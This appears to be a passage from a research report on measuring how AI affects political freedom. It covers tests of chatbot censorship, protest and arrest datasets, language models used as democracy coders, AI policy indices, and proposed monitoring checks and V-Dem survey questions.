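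This apparent censorship may have another cause, since American models also favoured their home country. After adjusting for how each model rated other countries, the study estimated a home bias of 9.5 points for Google's Gemini and 9.2 for Qwen, another Chinese model. No law requires Google to praise the American press, so a flattering answer isn't enough to show that a government interfered. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025) has the same limitation. It tests eight models for authoritarian values and examines their opinions of world leaders and their choice of role models. These tests can reveal a political leaning but not its source.

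A test for censorship should count refusals and false statements on a fixed list of political questions, in the languages people use. For models with downloadable weights, researchers could also compare answers from the company's app with answers from a copy of the model on their own computer. If only the app refuses to discuss a massacre, somebody has added a restriction to the service. The researchers would still need to find out whether a law required it or the company was being cautious.

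### Arrests, protests and silence

Freedom House says its China Dissent Monitor is the only public database of protests in China. It has recorded nearly 14,000 events since June 2022. Freedom House's *Protests, censorship increase as labor disputes over unpaid wages reach new peak* gives 5,343 events for 2025, 44% more than the 3,704 in 2024. Workers led just over half of the protests in the last quarter of 2025.

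The quarterly figures make the rise harder to interpret. The last quarter of 2025 had 1,363 events, only 8% more than a year earlier. This implies about 1,260 events in the last quarter of 2024, compared with an average of about 810 in the three quarters before it. Either protest increased by more than half in late 2024, or Freedom House got better at finding it. AI could also lower the count even if just as many people are protesting, by filtering out posts about protests before researchers save them.

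Lists of arrests and detentions have similar problems, because families may stay silent and courts may describe a political case as fraud. The CIVICUS Monitor, run by an international alliance of civil society organisations, publishes country updates on detentions and protests. The updates are useful leads, but the Monitor's overall rating adds little for a country like China, which is already in the lowest category, "closed".

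Event datasets that cover more countries come out late. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025) describes 22,507 events in 152 countries from 2000 to 2023, up from 5,985 events in the previous version. Most of the increase came from coding Freedom House's annual country reports for the first time, so a researcher who used the new events to check Freedom House's scores would largely be checking them against Freedom House's own reports.

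The dataset has a category for increased surveillance, which covers people's movements, social media and private messages. One of the codebook's examples is Hungary's use of spyware on more than 200 targets. The codebook says this came to light in 2019, but journalists revealed it in July 2021. A wrong date like this could matter more than a missing event in a study that compares the years before and after a system's launch.

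Definitions can affect totals even more. *From Text to Events* (Wilson, Martin-Morales and Nelson, 2026) used language models to extract nearly 200,000 events from Freedom House reports covering 1990 to 2024. The consortium's coders worked from many of the same reports, yet their whole dataset is about a ninth of that size. The extra decade explains part of the gap, but much of it must come from different definitions of an event. *From Text to Events* links every event to the original passage, so readers can at least check each decision.

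Self-censorship leaves no event to count, but pollsters can ask people about it. Afrobarometer, which runs surveys in more than 30 African countries every few years, has asked how often people have to be careful about what they say about politics. The most frightened respondents may not answer honestly.

A list experiment gives respondents some protection because none of them has to admit individually to self-censorship. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four ordinary activities and report only how many they have done. The other half see the same list plus a fifth item, such as avoiding a political post because the authorities might see it. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of people have censored themselves in this way.

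This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 39%. Self-censorship would have to change by about 18 percentage points between two such surveys for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Language models as coders

Language models can answer V-Dem's questions for every country in a few hours. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* gave GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 the wording of 54 V-Dem questions and the names of 171 countries, and asked them to score each country for 2023. It compared their answers with a V-Dem release published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have copied the 2023 scores.

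For a typical country, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with V-Dem's across the questions, and Llama's had a correlation of 0.50. But GPT-4o's scores were lower than the experts' in about 80% of countries, and Llama's were higher in 97%. The gaps were largest where V-Dem's experts disagreed with one another, mostly in poorer and less democratic countries, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

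Averaging the two models reduced the gap to about 0.1 of a category because their errors were, by chance, in opposite directions. Averaging may not work with newer models. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the test on 53 of the questions with three models from 2026: OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's downloadable Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers. The answers from all three were too pessimistic on average.

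| Coder | Same answer as V-Dem | Same answer where V-Dem's had changed since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 38% |
| JEV | 54% | 36% |
| Repeating V-Dem's 2022 answers | About 90% | 0% |

The last row follows from the study's data, in which only 877 of 9,041 answers had changed since 2022. Most of V-Dem's answers stay the same from year to year, so high agreement is poor evidence that a model can detect change. The models' results on the changed answers don't settle whether they can detect it either, because the study's questions covered only 2023. A model could have given the right answer for that year even if it would have given the same answer for 2022.

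In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) had four models score the power of society and of the state in 12 countries for each decade. For China, the correlation between the scores for society and V-Dem's civil society index was 0.89 for levels and 0.66 for changes. For France, it was 0.87 for levels and 0.40 for changes. The scores for state power had almost no correlation with changes in V-Dem's measure of state authority, which hardly varies in established states.

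V-Dem's past scores were public when the companies trained the newer models. Denney and DiGiuseppe warn that a model could therefore agree with V-Dem because it memorised the scores or was trained on many articles that cite them. There is little sign that the newer models had memorised the 2023 answers exactly, since they did about as well on the changed answers as GPT-4o did, and GPT-4o could not have seen them. But a model that had learned only a country's general reputation would still look accurate in most years.

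A fair test is possible before March 2027. Researchers could record models' answers for 2025 and 2026 now, deposit them, and compare the differences between the two years with the changes in V-Dem's next release. They should also include stronger models than GPT-6 Luna, which Denney and DiGiuseppe ran with its reasoning turned off, because a model that can reason and search the web would probably do better.

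### Could models provide monthly scores?

At the prices Denney and DiGiuseppe report, using GPT-6 Luna to answer all 53 questions for 171 countries would cost about 11 US cents. But a model whose training ended a year ago has no information about last month, so it would need a new set of documents every month. That would cost more, and the model's answers would depend on what journalists had managed to publish.

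Random variation is a bigger problem. The V-Dem data show 877 changes a year, or about 73 a month. When Denney and DiGiuseppe sent GPT-6 Luna identical requests twice, on various tasks, 3% to 5% of the answers differed. At that rate, a monthly run of 9,041 questions would produce roughly 260 to 425 false changes. Even if the model caught every real change, there would be at least three false changes for each real one. Asking each question several times would help, but an update to the model could still shift scores in many countries at once.

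GPT-6 Luna's confidence is not a reliable way to filter out its mistakes. It gave its answers to the V-Dem questions an average probability of 91%, but only 52% matched. JEV was much better calibrated.

Language models can therefore already produce useful monthly alerts, each with a link to its source, but not a reliable monthly index. V-Dem could help researchers develop one by letting them check whether a model's monthly scores shift at about the dates that V-Dem's experts enter for changes.

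V-Dem may also use models to support its experts. In *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Maerz and Weidmann propose having a model with web access draft background information, with references, for each question, country and year. Experts would then check it. Their pilot uses version 16 of the dataset and prepares for an experiment during the coding of version 17. This would give V-Dem a record of the facts behind a score, which it now lacks. But if every expert on a country reads the same draft, an omission could mislead all of them, so V-Dem should randomly choose some experts to work without the draft.

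### Ratings of AI policy

Some indices with "AI" and "democracy" in their names don't measure AI's effects on political freedom. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates countries' AI policies and practices, including how they implement UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It covered 30 countries in 2020 and 75 in 2022. A good rating may show that a government has accepted sound principles, but not that its police follow them. China, for example, endorsed the UNESCO recommendation, which says that governments should not use AI for mass surveillance.

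*AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues, describes a pilot index of how vulnerable 27 countries are to future harm, with scores from 28.6 for China to 86.2 for Denmark (higher is safer). It combines 29 indicators specific to AI with 88 general ones, such as measures of democratic health. The general indicators are included partly so that an authoritarian government scores worse than a democratic one with the same AI. That may be sensible for a warning, but it makes the index unsuitable for testing whether AI harms democracy, because the score already partly measures democracy. A country's rank can also depend on the formula. New Zealand falls from 10th to 19th if strengths in some areas do less to offset a weakness in another.

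Policy ratings may still help explain why the same technology does more damage in one country than in another. Researchers should use them for that and measure the damage separately.

### A monitoring set for one country

Indonesia would be a good place to try a small set of measurements, because its government is interested in AI surveillance and its index scores are still high enough to fall. One or two researchers who read Indonesian could probably run the following checks.

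| When | What to check | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Tenders from the police and ministries | A system to search social media or match faces |
| Monthly | Blocked websites and network outages | New blocks on news or opposition sites |
| Monthly | 100 fixed political questions to popular chatbots | New refusals on the same topic |
| Monthly | Arrests over online posts, from courts and local rights groups | More arrests, or arrests before planned protests |
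| Monthly | Protests, from news reports and local groups | A drop while the usual grievances continue |
| Yearly | V-Dem's indicators for monitoring, arrests and free discussion | A decline larger than the uncertainty in the scores |
| Yearly | A list experiment on self-censorship | A large rise |
| After a disclosure | When the system started, how many people it covers and whom the police targeted | Changes that began with the system, not with the news about it |

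The monthly checks would often give false alarms. If each of the five had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a year would be 95%. If the researchers acted only when two different checks gave a warning in the same quarter, the chance would fall to about 48%. A shorter window would reduce it further but could miss real cases, because arrests may come months after a purchase. An alarm should lead someone to investigate, not automatically change a score.

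The monthly records would be most valuable after a leak. If a newspaper reveals in 2029 that police have searched private messages since 2027, the researchers can check the records for changes in arrests and protests from 2027 onwards. Some of this evidence would be impossible to collect later, because chatbots change and censors delete posts.

### Questions V-Dem could add

Four new expert questions would cover the most serious gaps in the Digital Society Survey and the democracy indices. As in most V-Dem questions, lower scores would mean less freedom.

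| Draft question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much of what people write about politics online, including in private messages, do the authorities search automatically? | Almost all of it | Almost none |
| If someone attends a peaceful protest against the government, how likely are the authorities to identify that person later from cameras or phone records? | Extremely likely | Extremely unlikely |
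| On how many sensitive political topics do widely used chatbots refuse to answer, or mislead users, because of government rules or pressure? | Almost all | None |
| If the country's leader gave the security forces an unlawful order, how much of it could automated systems carry out without people who might refuse? | Almost all of it | Almost none |

The first two questions leave out the term "AI" because it could make experts answer more harshly. The first also defines monitoring as automatic searching, so experts would no longer have to decide whether storing messages counts as monitoring. Each question would need three intermediate answers and its own vignettes.

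After each question, V-Dem should ask its experts whether they based their answer mainly on official documents, first-hand accounts, news reports, or a guess from what similar governments do. An analyst could then check whether a decline remains after leaving out the guesses. This would directly test whether experts' alarm about AI had lowered the scores, and V-Dem could add it to its existing monitoring question even if it adopted none of the other proposed questions.

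With five experts in each of 179 countries, the four questions would require about 3,600 extra answers a year, so V-Dem might start with 20 or 30 countries. Experts should also rate the years since 2015, to give researchers a baseline from before most governments had these tools. The question about unlawful orders would mostly produce guesses today, because few security forces could replace many of their people with AI. V-Dem could ask it every few years until that changes.
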